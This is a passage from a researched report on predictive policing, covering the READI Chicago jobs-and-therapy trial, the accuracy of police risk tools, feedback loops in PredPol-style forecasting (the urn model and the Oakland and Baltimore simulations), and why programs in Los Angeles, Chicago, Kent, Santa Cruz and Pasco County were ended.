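Heller and colleagues oppose using the same scores to direct police. The model finds likely victims, and the researchers have no evidence that it would find shooters equally well. Most of the people it flags will not become victims. Mistakenly offering someone a place in a social program is unlikely to hurt them, but police attention can infringe on people's civil liberties.

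### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, tested whether jobs and therapy can lower the risk of gun violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the program with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. A lottery offered about half of them an 18-month subsidized job with cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead them into violence and respond differently. Participants worked up to 29.5 hours a week, often cleaning parks or packing meals at first, and could earn a $25 gift card for each therapy session.

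An algorithm closely related to Heller's picked some of the men in the study from police records, outreach workers who knew the neighborhoods referred others, and a smaller group came from prison, jail or parole. Community organizations then made the offers, and the police did not get the names.

The men in the study were in extreme danger. Before it began, they had been arrested an average of 17 times, and 35 percent had been shot. In the control group, there were 11 shooting or homicide victimizations for every 100 men over 20 months.

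Of the men who received an offer, 55 percent attended at least one day, although many people had doubted that such men would join a program with rules and early mornings. Those who stayed active worked in about 75 percent of the weeks available. Among men referred by outreach workers, 78 percent took part, compared with 37 percent of the men the algorithm had picked, who were much harder to find.

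The main outcome, chosen in advance, was an index that weighted three measures of serious violence equally. The index barely changed, and the separate measures went in different directions, as the table shows. The figures, from the UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), compare men who took part with similar men in the control group.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Referred by outreach workers |
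|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Victim of a shooting or homicide | 12% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% more | Small decrease |

None of the results for participants as a whole was significant after a correction for testing three outcomes. For the men referred by outreach workers, the falls in both shooting measures remained significant after the correction. The study found no significant effect for the men referred by the algorithm, but too few of them took part to measure the effect precisely.

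The headline 65 percent fall in arrests is based on few events. It amounts to 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or roughly 15 fewer in total, since 55 percent of about 1,230 men took part.

Like the study of the 2013 list, the READI study used arrests to measure shootings. This works if the program does not change a shooter's chance of arrest. Arrests are a better measure for READI because the police did not know who was in the program, so it had no obvious way to change that chance. The 2013 pilot consisted of police attention, which could have changed it.

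*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the research, calls the change in the trial's main index negligible. But the Crime Lab, assessing the same trial, says the benefits outweigh the costs by at least 4 to 1 and perhaps 20 to 1.

The second claim comes from weighting each crime by the harm it does, so homicides and shootings count far more than robberies. This is a sensible way to judge a program meant to prevent deaths. The researchers specified the analysis in advance, and the overall saving was statistically significant (p = 0.03). But the higher ratio also assumes that each arrest represents several unsolved crimes. If 5 percent of non-fatal shootings lead to an arrest, as in Chicago in 2016, one arrest counts as 20 shootings. The exact ratio is therefore much less certain than the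 conclusion that the program was probably worth its cost of about $46,000 a participant.

The trial also showed that outreach workers know things that are not in police files. They tended to refer men with lower scores than those the algorithm picked, yet both groups later had similar rates of gun violence. When Bhatt and colleagues split the outreach referrals by score, nearly all the benefit came from the minority whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and the groups were too small to be sure of it. If it holds up, a city would do best to offer help to men whom outreach workers refer and the algorithm rates as high risk.

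It is less clear why outreach referrals responded better. Outreach workers said they looked for men who were ready to change, and these men also received more of the program. The Crime Lab promised in 2023 to study the effects after 40 months. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds interviews with about 100 participants but still reports the earlier trial results.

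### How accurate are the risk tools that police use?

Police use most risk tools to assess risks unrelated to gang shootings, such as whether a man they have been called about is likely to attack his partner again. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, reviewed 29 studies of 28 such tools, covering 256,125 people. Eighteen of the studies were about partner violence.

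Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The pooled results in the review ranged from 0.64, for partner violence tools, to 0.73. Ryland and colleagues call this range poor to moderate.

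To see what 0.64 means in practice, suppose police attend 1,000 homes, violence will recur in 200 of them, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If officers set the threshold low enough to flag half of the 200, they will also flag about 245 of the other 800 homes. About 29 percent of the flagged homes will see more violence, compared with 20 percent of homes picked at random. The scores therefore help somewhat in deciding whom to visit first, but they don't justify leaving the other homes alone, since half of the repeat violence will happen there.

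The review found that most studies did not properly report false alarms, missed cases or whether predicted risks matched actual ones. A police force needs those numbers more than the AUC, because they determine how many people it will treat wrongly. But Ryland and colleagues also found that some newer tools performed well, and they want researchers to focus on testing those.

Courts use similar tools, with similar results. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies, and higher accuracy when a tool's developers had co-written the study, so police forces should be careful about relying on a developer's own figures.

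Durham Constabulary in England built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers at the University of Cambridge. The tool sorted people under arrest into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending over two years, to help officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation program, Checkpoint, instead of prosecution. When its developers tested it on later arrests, it put about 63 percent of people in the right group. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what percentage would have been right if everyone had been put in the most common group. Even if evaluations found that Checkpoint worked, they would not show that HART chose the right people for it.

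Amsterdam's Top600, which began in 2011, selects people by fixed criteria instead of a statistical forecast. The city and the police list about 600 people with records of robbery, burglary or violence, and dozens of agencies combine swift punishment with help such as housing, debt advice or treatment. The city has reported that people on the list commit fewer serious crimes than before. But people join the list after a run of serious offenses, and young men tend to grow out of crime, so some improvement was likely anyway. A convincing evaluation would need to compare them with people who had similar records but were not on the list, and the city's before-and-after figures do not include that comparison.

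## Can police records make the forecasts reinforce themselves?

Officers who patrol the boxes on a map or visit the people on a list record what they find, and those records go into the next forecast. Critics of predictive policing argue that the software can therefore confirm its own predictions, as in the invented example of a street corner where extra patrols led the model to flag the corner again. This feedback loop could keep police in a neighborhood that never had more crime than the one next to it.

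Researchers have proved that the feedback loop exists in a simple mathematical model and reproduced it in computer simulations of Oakland and Baltimore. Field studies have measured only whom police arrested and where crime was forecast.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem mathematically. In the model, a city has two districts, North and South, and one officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a black ball for each one in South. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color. The chance that the officer visits a district therefore equals its share of recorded crime, and the department learns nothing that day about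 the district the officer doesn't visit.

In the invented run below, the two districts are identical, and an officer finds a crime on half of the visits to each. The urn starts with five balls of each color.

| Day | Officer goes to | Finds a crime? | Balls (North, South) | Chance of going North next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Yes | 6, 5 | 55% |
| 2 | North | Yes | 7, 5 | 58% |
| 3 | South | No | 7, 5 | 58% |
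| 4 | North | Yes | 8, 5 | 62% |

North's bad luck would even out over time if the officer picked a district by tossing a coin each morning, but in the urn model it doesn't, because each discovery affects where the officer goes next.

If the districts are identical, North's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the number of balls at the start. With five balls of each color, that value lies between 21 and 79 percent in 95 percent of runs. With 100 of each, the range narrows to between 43 and 57 percent, so a long record limits drift.

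A long record does not protect against a lopsided start. If police have always spent more time in North and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, North's final share will average 60 percent, because the model cannot detect that the districts are identical.

Ensign and colleagues prove that when the districts' crime rates differ, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the district with more crime, however small the difference. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to North and 11 percent of visits to South, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52 percent of them to South, but the urn model eventually sends them all there.

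### How long the loop takes

The proof is about what happens eventually, and with rates this close "eventually" is a very long time. On average, each district's pile of balls grows in proportion to its current size and its crime rate, so the two piles follow

S / S₀ = (N / N₀)^(λ_S / λ_N)

where N and S are the numbers of balls, N₀ and S₀ are the starting numbers, and λ_N and λ_S are the chances of finding a crime on a visit. For rates of 10 and 11 percent the exponent is 1.1. Before South has twice as many balls as North, North's own pile must grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). If the department starts with 500 records for each district and makes 100 visits a day, that takes roughly 400 years.

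The loop is much faster when the districts' crime rates differ more. If South has twice North's crime rate, the same department will send 90 percent of its patrols to South within about seven years, although two thirds would be the right share.

Discarding old records also speeds up the feedback. PredPol's model uses only a limited window of recent crime, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns in which each ball has a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. The districts with rates of 10 and 11 percent then reach a nine-to-one split in about six and a half years on average, because there is no longer a large stock of old records to keep the shares stable.

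Real software can concentrate patrols more than the urn model, which still sometimes sends an officer to the district with fewer records. PredPol's list stopped at 20 boxes, so the box ranked 21st got no directed patrol, even if its predicted rate was almost the same.

### Correcting the urn

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that when an officer finds a crime in one district, the department add a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn.

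Suppose the urn holds 90 red balls for North and 10 black balls for South, but the districts are identical and officers find a crime on half of their visits. In 100 visits, the officer goes North 90 times and finds 45 crimes, and goes South 10 times and finds 5. Adding a ball for each of the 50 crimes would keep the split at nine to one. Under the corrected rule, the department keeps 10 percent of the crimes found in North, or 4.5 on average, and 90 percent of those found in South, which is also 4.5. It therefore adds equal numbers of red and black balls on average, and the urn drifts back towards an even split.

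This works for any pair of crime rates. If n and s are the two districts' shares of the urn, then on a given day:

- the chance of adding a North ball is n × λ_N × s
- the chance of adding a South ball is s × λ_S × n

Both contain n × s, which cancels when one divides one by the other, leaving the true ratio λ_N to λ_S.

With this correction, the department in the example discards 41 of its 50 discoveries. Ensign and colleagues point out that it could instead keep them all and weight each in inverse proportion to how often police visit the district where it was made. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

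### Why it matters who reports the crime

So far the urn model has included only crime that police discover. Reported crime differs because a resident of South can phone in a burglary while the only officer is in North.

Suppose the crime rate is 20 percent in South and 10 percent in North, for both discovered and reported crime, so South should get two thirds of the patrols. Let w be the weight of reported crime in the data, from 0 to 1. In the long run South's share of patrols, s, has to equal its share of new records:

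s = [0.2w + 0.2(1 − w)s] / [0.3w + (1 − w)(0.1(1 − s) + 0.2s)]

The terms with s in them are the loop, and they shrink as w grows. Solving for s gives:

| Weight of reported crime | South's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 66.7% |

Even a small amount of reported crime keeps the feedback loop from running away completely, and when reported crime gets 90 percent of the weight, the error is under one percentage point. The loop is therefore a serious problem for forecasts of drug dealing, which police mostly have to find for themselves, but probably a minor one for forecasts of burglary.

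In this calculation, Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how often they report it. They suspect that these assumptions make their results for mixed data look better than they would be in practice.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already simulated the loop with real police records. They chose drug crime because they could compare the records with data that didn't come from the police. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents who match the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a city grid.

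The estimates were fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density. But in the police records, areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Black residents would have been in flagged squares at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm had reproduced the pattern in the records. This was not yet a feedback loop, because no simulated patrol had added anything to the data.

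To test for a loop, they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime in any square the algorithm flagged, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged squares and elsewhere then widened steadily. The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on the assumed 20 percent.

One objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents were for drug possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Lum adds that the feedback loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because the simulation of extra discoveries does not use them.

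Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model and their correction on the same Oakland data. The area with the most police records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in the first area was only 1.6 times that in the second, so the first should have received 61 percent of the patrols. When the model used only discovered crime, it ended up sending every patrol there. Weighting discovered and reported crime equally brought the share closer to 61 percent, but it was still wrong. With the correction, the model reached the right share.

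The researchers also tested PredPol's own algorithm over a simulated year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right value. When they filtered the discovered crimes before feeding them to the algorithm, the shares fluctuated around the correct value, though with a lot of noise. A department could do this without access to the software's code, because the filter changes only the input data.

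### The company's answer

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland study by saying that the company did not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers" (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). PredPol mainly used crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft.

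This is a good answer to the strongest version of the criticism. The urn model supports it, since the loop almost disappears when nearly all the data is reported crime. HRDAG replies that crime reporting rates also differ between neighborhoods. That is true, but the resulting bias is in the data from the start and does not grow because of patrols.

The answer was not true for every customer, however. The Markup (2021) found that the software issued nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offenses for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advised police not to include crimes without clear victims, but that departments made their own decisions.

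Officers can also distort reported crime by the way they record it. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, simulated this by removing or adding a percentage of crimes in the data. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the model's estimates changed noticeably only when many crimes were removed, but adding 10 percent was enough to change them.

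### Three methods in Baltimore

The Oakland simulations did not compare the software with what police would otherwise do. The Baltimore study, by Samin Semsar and colleagues, compared PredPol's aftershock model with two ordinary heat maps, one using the past month of crime and the other at least a year. It simulated 300 days from January 2019, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reported crime, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

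Each day, the method under test assigned officers to neighborhoods, where they detected some of the crimes that had happened. The next day's data included those detections and, in the settings with reported crime, a random 40 percent of all crimes.

All three methods developed feedback loops. The aftershock model was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in police presence relative to crime. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight settings under the aftershock model, compared with six under the one-month heat map and three under the heat map covering a longer period. By the last day, the longer-period heat map was the most accurate in six settings.

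In this simulation, the software outperformed ordinary hot spots policing over the first year, but its lead was shrinking. The researchers expect it might do worse over a longer period. They did not simulate one because changes in the real crime pattern would have become hard to separate from the feedback loop.

In the Baltimore simulations, the direction in which patrols shifted depended on the type of crime, because a feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern the records contain. When the aftershock model used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighborhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighborhoods in most settings, and areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton received more police than their share of crime would justify. Black neighborhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations.

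The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of the loop. It assumes that one officer detects half of a neighborhood's crimes that day and that two officers detect three quarters, far more than real patrols find. It also treats recorded crime as all the crime that occurred, and assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere.

According to the Baltimore study, Adriane Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on simulated crimes placed at random, and hot spots formed within 48 days. When they removed the feedback, no hot spots appeared. The Baltimore researchers point out that police in the simulation could visit only 10 areas at a time, so this limit might explain the hot spots just as well as the algorithm does.

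None of these models accounts for the possibility that patrols prevent crime. This is a large omission for burglary, because a patrol that deters burglars reduces the number of reports from a box and so lowers its rank in the next forecast. The forecast then weakens itself instead of reinforcing itself, and the software moves police away from places where they have succeeded. Drug offenses are different, as the hypothetical street corner shows.

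### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, looked for bias in real arrests from the Los Angeles trial that compared the software's maps with the analysts' maps. The article discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were also directors of PredPol.

The table adds up their figures for the three divisions. They scaled the software figures for North Hollywood to match that division's larger number of analyst days.

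| Arrests | Analyst days | Software days |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole divisions** | | |
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |
| **Inside the boxes** | | |
| Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

Across whole divisions, the mix of people arrested was nearly identical on analyst days and software days. There were enough arrests to detect a shift of about two percentage points in the Black share. But the boxes accounted for only 3 percent of arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on software days. Even if every extra arrest in the software's boxes had been of a Black person, the Black share across whole divisions would have risen by less than two points, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a bias confined to the boxes.

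Arrests inside the boxes are the better evidence, and police made almost twice as many there on software days as on control days (326 against 169). The Black share of those arrests was seven percentage points higher on software days, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.40). With so few arrests, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 11 points or more. The data are therefore consistent with either no bias or a moderate bias.

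Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the software's boxes. Arrests per crime were about the same under both maps in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the software in Foothill. But the crime counts behind these rates seem too high. In Southwest, the researchers count 1,937 crimes in the software's boxes over 117 days, or nearly 17 a day in 1.3 percent of the division's area. They put the city's total at about 180,000 crimes a year, which averages 23 a day for a whole division. The counts probably cover a longer period than the trial days, but the researchers do not specify the period. The comparison may still be fair if they counted crimes in both maps' boxes the same way.

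Dividing arrests by recorded crime can also hide extra policing. If officers discover more offenses in a box because they are there more often, both numbers go up.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that they could not say whether Los Angeles police were already arresting too many Black and Latino people under either map. If the analyst and the software used the same police records, both maps would share any bias in them, and the trial could not detect it. The trial also does not test the feedback loop, because the model's inputs were reported property crimes, not these arrests. It does provide fair evidence that replacing an analyst with this software, using this kind of data, did not greatly change who was arrested across a division.

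### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

The Markup's analysis covers many more places. It uses 5.9 million of the PredPol forecasts that reporters found on an unsecured server, from 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The reporters compared the number of forecasts in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, with who lived there.

In 32 of the 38 places (84 percent), Black or Latino people made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted block groups than in the place as a whole. The 32 seem to include any place where either group was overrepresented, which would often happen by chance. Black residents were overrepresented in 25 places and Latino residents in 21, barely more than half. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were overrepresented in 27.

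The relationship also appears across all block groups, not only the extremes, but it is weak. The median correlation between a block group's number of forecasts and its share of Black residents was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

In one of the more extreme cases, PredPol's software predicted an assault at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the forecasts were repeated because the department had set up too many shifts.

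MacDonald attributed the overall pattern to people in the targeted areas reporting more crime. The Markup did not test this. It compared forecasts with population and arrests but not with the number of victims or crime reports in each block group, so we can't tell from its figures whether the forecasts were biased or accurately predicted crime that falls hardest on poor neighborhoods. Either way, the residents of those neighborhoods would see most of the extra patrols.

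The Markup added up each area's forecasts over the whole period, so its figures do not show whether the disparities grew, as they would in a feedback loop. A loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts, and there is little evidence that they did. Plainfield's police hardly used them, and in Los Angeles the police commission's inspector general found that officers had logged less than a minute at most locations. In the departments that supplied usable arrest data, The Markup found no strong link between the number of forecasts in an area and the number of arrests.

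Defendants would have trouble finding out whether crime prediction software led to their charges. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said its members are not told when it does, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

### What a technical fix would need

In 2018, a team led by Mohler proposed a different fix, a penalty that pushes the model towards equal patrols for each racial and ethnic group. They estimated that in Indianapolis the standard model would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The penalty made the forecasts less accurate, though the team thought they might still beat human analysts.

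PredPol did not adopt the change or send the study to its customers. MacDonald told The Markup that the change would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. This objection is reasonable if the forecasts use crimes that victims report, because equal patrols would then give less protection to people who need more. It would be a poor objection for drug crime, where the records may reflect past patrols more than need.

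The correction from Ensign and colleagues avoids this dilemma because it aims at the true crime rate in each place, not at equal patrols. But it requires a department to know whether each record came from officers or residents, and how often police actually visited each area. When The Markup asked departments for data on officers' visits to the boxes, nearly all refused, many because they had stopped using the software and no longer had access. Only two supplied any data, and one of them, Portage, Michigan, sent two days of it from a period of almost three years. If officers ignore the forecasts and go elsewhere, a correction based on the forecasts will adjust for patrols that never took place.

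A department could also send a few patrols to places chosen at random, regardless of the forecast. In the urn model, an officer who picks districts at random learns their true crime rates, because the records no longer influence which districts the officer visits. Some patrol time would go to places with little crime.

The simplest remedy is to leave discovered crime out of the data, as PredPol advised its customers to do. The department then has no forecast for drug dealing and similar offenses, which is probably a good thing given the Oakland results. Removing discovered crime stops the loop, but it does not help people who do not call the police. In a simulation based on Bogotá, districts where victims seldom reported crime got too few predicted hot spots.

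## Why were so many programs cancelled?

Between 2017 and 2020, police in Santa Cruz, Kent, Chicago and Los Angeles gave up predictive policing programs that had drawn attention from forces around the world. The police usually gave reasons other than failure, such as money or a change of strategy, though critics often take the cancellations as proof that the tools failed. In Los Angeles and Chicago, inspectors general found that neither department had the records or evaluations to determine what its programs had achieved.

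### Los Angeles: Operation LASER

Operation LASER began in the Los Angeles Police Department's Newton division in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 divisions by 2018. Each division kept a list of about 12 "chronic offenders". At first, analysts gave people five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a previous handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. The police also drew LASER Zones around clusters of gun crime and sent extra patrols there.

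After residents and civil liberties groups objected at a public meeting in July 2018, Los Angeles's civilian Police Commission ordered a review. Its inspector general published the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019. The police had already stopped using the offender lists but did not tell the public until that month.

The divisions used different methods to choose the 637 people in the offender database. Of the eight divisions that the inspector general's staff visited, two ignored the points system, five took names from officers' informal referrals, and three included people whose only arrests were for property crime. Of the 637 people, 112 had no points. Among the 255 whose points the database itemized, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violence.

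The inspector general could not determine how the list had affected the people on it. The database did not record when staff marked someone active or inactive, so nobody could compare a person's arrests before and after joining the list. It contained 2,250 updates on arrests, stops and attempted visits, but for about half of them the inspector general could not tell whether the program had prompted the action. Most people on the list had few or no recorded contacts with police, who often looked for them without success.

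The program's aim had also shifted. Its designers wanted to "extract" violent offenders from a neighborhood, presumably by arresting them, but some divisions later sent people letters to deter them from further crime. An arrest would count as a success under the original aim and a failure under the later one.

The records of patrol time in the zones were unreliable. Police logged 138,498 hours in the zones in 2018, of which 51 percent came from parked, empty cars. The department argued that even an empty police car deters crime. But three of the zones contained police buildings, so cars in the station parking lots counted as patrols. Parked cars in these three zones supplied up to a third of the city's total hours.

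Violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent elsewhere in the same divisions. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven divisions and the same or worse in six, about what one would expect if the zones made no difference.

The only evaluations came from the pilot in Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Chance alone probably doesn't explain so large a fall, but many things besides the program can change in one division in a year. The evaluator, Justice & Security Strategies, had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal money spent on it. The inspector general knew of no further study as the program spread to 15 more divisions.

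The police ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. Their spokesman said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Days earlier, the police chief, Michel Moore, had told the commission that the department's data programs had led to the lowest crime rates in years. One commissioner welcomed the decision, saying it recognized that the programs had eroded public trust.

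### Los Angeles: PredPol

The inspector general had different problems with PredPol. Two systems tracked how long officers spent in its boxes, and their totals disagreed. One relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, and the other used GPS. For 2018, the code system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire division, while GPS recorded 901. In Harbor, the code system recorded 9 hours and GPS recorded 373. The inspector general therefore did not try to compare patrol time with crime by division.

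Every division had access to the software, so the city also had no comparison group. Recorded patrol time in the boxes rose by 41 percent citywide from 2017 to 2018 and vehicle crime fell by 3 percent, but no one can tell from those two figures whether the patrols caused the fall.

The GPS records for January 2019 contain 24,247 visits to the boxes. Three quarters lasted less than a minute, so on most visits officers were probably driving through. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building.

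Those visits add up to about two hours a day per division, compared with more than ten hours a day in the randomized trial described earlier. If patrols worked as well as Mohler and colleagues estimated on days when the software chose the locations, two hours a day would prevent about one crime every eight or nine days in each division, or 1.4 percent of the total. A drop that small would not show up in the city's crime figures, so the review could not have detected a benefit even if the developers were right about their product.

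PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said he would have been "more surprised and suspicious" if the inspector general had found that PredPol reduced crime (The Next Web, 2019). He argued that it is virtually impossible to attribute a rise or fall in crime to one thing. That is true of citywide totals, but the randomized trial in the same city had avoided this problem, and the police could have continued it at little cost.

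The department adjusted the program in October 2019 but kept it. According to Government Technology, Moore said the police needed location-based strategies and disagreed that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Six months later, in a memo dated April 15, 2020, the police ended use of the program immediately. They blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, according to BuzzFeed News, which quotes the memo.

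Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). This is puzzling because the inspector general had found a year earlier that the company supplied the software free. The police had recently paid about $50,000 for server maintenance, which does not account for the larger sum. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, told BuzzFeed News that community organizing had ended it. Both explanations may be partly right, since a program with no proven benefit and many opponents is easy to cut.

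### Chicago: the list that nobody updated

Chicago retired its Strategic Subject List and a successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, on November 1, 2019, almost three months before the Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The R Street Institute attributes the decision to the inspector general's criticisms. The police had told the office in August that they intended to end the program, but the inspector general was already reviewing it by then, so the review may have played a part.

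Funding is a more likely reason. The department had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the models, and the last grant ended on September 30, 2019. That January, the department still had no plan for running the models without the grant. By August it still did not have the algorithm, which the Illinois Institute of Technology had built and operated.

The police also did not update the scores from August 2016 to January 2019, so people first arrested in 2017 had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores. A smaller number of records contained obvious errors, such as crimes attributed to people who were already dead.

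The model scored only people whom police had arrested in the previous four years, which could include someone arrested for speeding. The list was supposed to find likely victims, but a gunshot victim with no arrests got no score because police files had no unique number for victims.

The inspector general found that the scores were out of date but could not determine whether they had prevented any violence. RAND had evaluated the first version, but nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The federal government had extended the grant partly to pay for an evaluation of versions 5 and 6.

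An evaluation would also have been harder by then. RAND's method required comparison with similar people who were not on the list, and hardly any such people remained once nearly 400,000 people had scores. Researchers could still have compared people just above and just below a cutoff for police visits. But the score was only one of several things that could lead to a visit, and the police did not monitor who looked up the scores or how they used them.

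Police use of the scores went well beyond prevention. From March 2015, officers wrote them into arrest reports. Police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had been using the scores since 2015, and prosecutors and the mayor's office had received some. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed 16 percent as members. People who received a warning visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if none of their earlier arrests had led to a conviction.

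### Kent, Santa Cruz and the smaller departments

In silent tests, the model had predicted more crime than the analyst, which gave Kent Police better evidence of accurate forecasts than almost any other force had. The force still let its PredPol contract lapse in March 2018. Superintendent John Phillips cited a new policing model centered on victims and witnesses, according to Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols*. The BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that he also said the software had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had reduced crime with it.

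Kent had adopted the software across the county after a four-month trial in which street violence fell by 6 percent, a drop that could easily have happened without any program. Recorded crime then rose in the first year, which the police blamed on officers not knowing how to use the software. In 2018 the local officers' association still considered the software useful but said officers had less time for it. MacDonald described Kent as a "customer on pause".

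Several small American departments said they saw no benefit. Palo Alto, California, tried PredPol for three years, and its spokeswoman said, "We didn't get any value out of it," according to a 2019 news report archived by News Sniffer. The software gave its officers information they already had. Nearby Mountain View spent more than $60,000 over five years before stopping. The R Street Institute reports that police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, came to a similar conclusion.

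In June 2020, Santa Cruz, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. KQED reports that the police had already dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief and promised a more community-focused approach. Mills supported the ban "until such time that it can be peer reviewed and scientifically proven".

The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) bans city departments from using predictive policing or face recognition software unless the council first finds that the technology meets the standard of validated, peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". A company could perhaps meet the research requirement, since the Los Angeles trial appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Proving that a tool will not perpetuate bias would be far harder. Residents can sue to enforce the ordinance after giving the city 90 days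 to correct a violation.

### Pasco County: the program that ended in court

In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began a program it called intelligence-led policing. It used an algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes deputies citing families for long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. Wilson's organization, the Institute for Justice, represented the plaintiffs, but some of the strongest evidence came from the sheriff's own files, including an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

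One plaintiff, Robert Jones, said that Pasco Sheriff's Office deputies came to the house hundreds of times in a year. They arrested Jones six times, once over long grass, and Jones's son 16 times, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The office also kept a list of schoolchildren it considered at risk. It could flag a child for one D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of a crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*.

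Four residents sued in March 2021. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the sheriff's office denied the program was predictive policing and said it relied on criminal histories and schoolchildren's known risks. Separately, a Florida appeals court ruled that the office had broken public records law by withholding documents about the program, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought that case.

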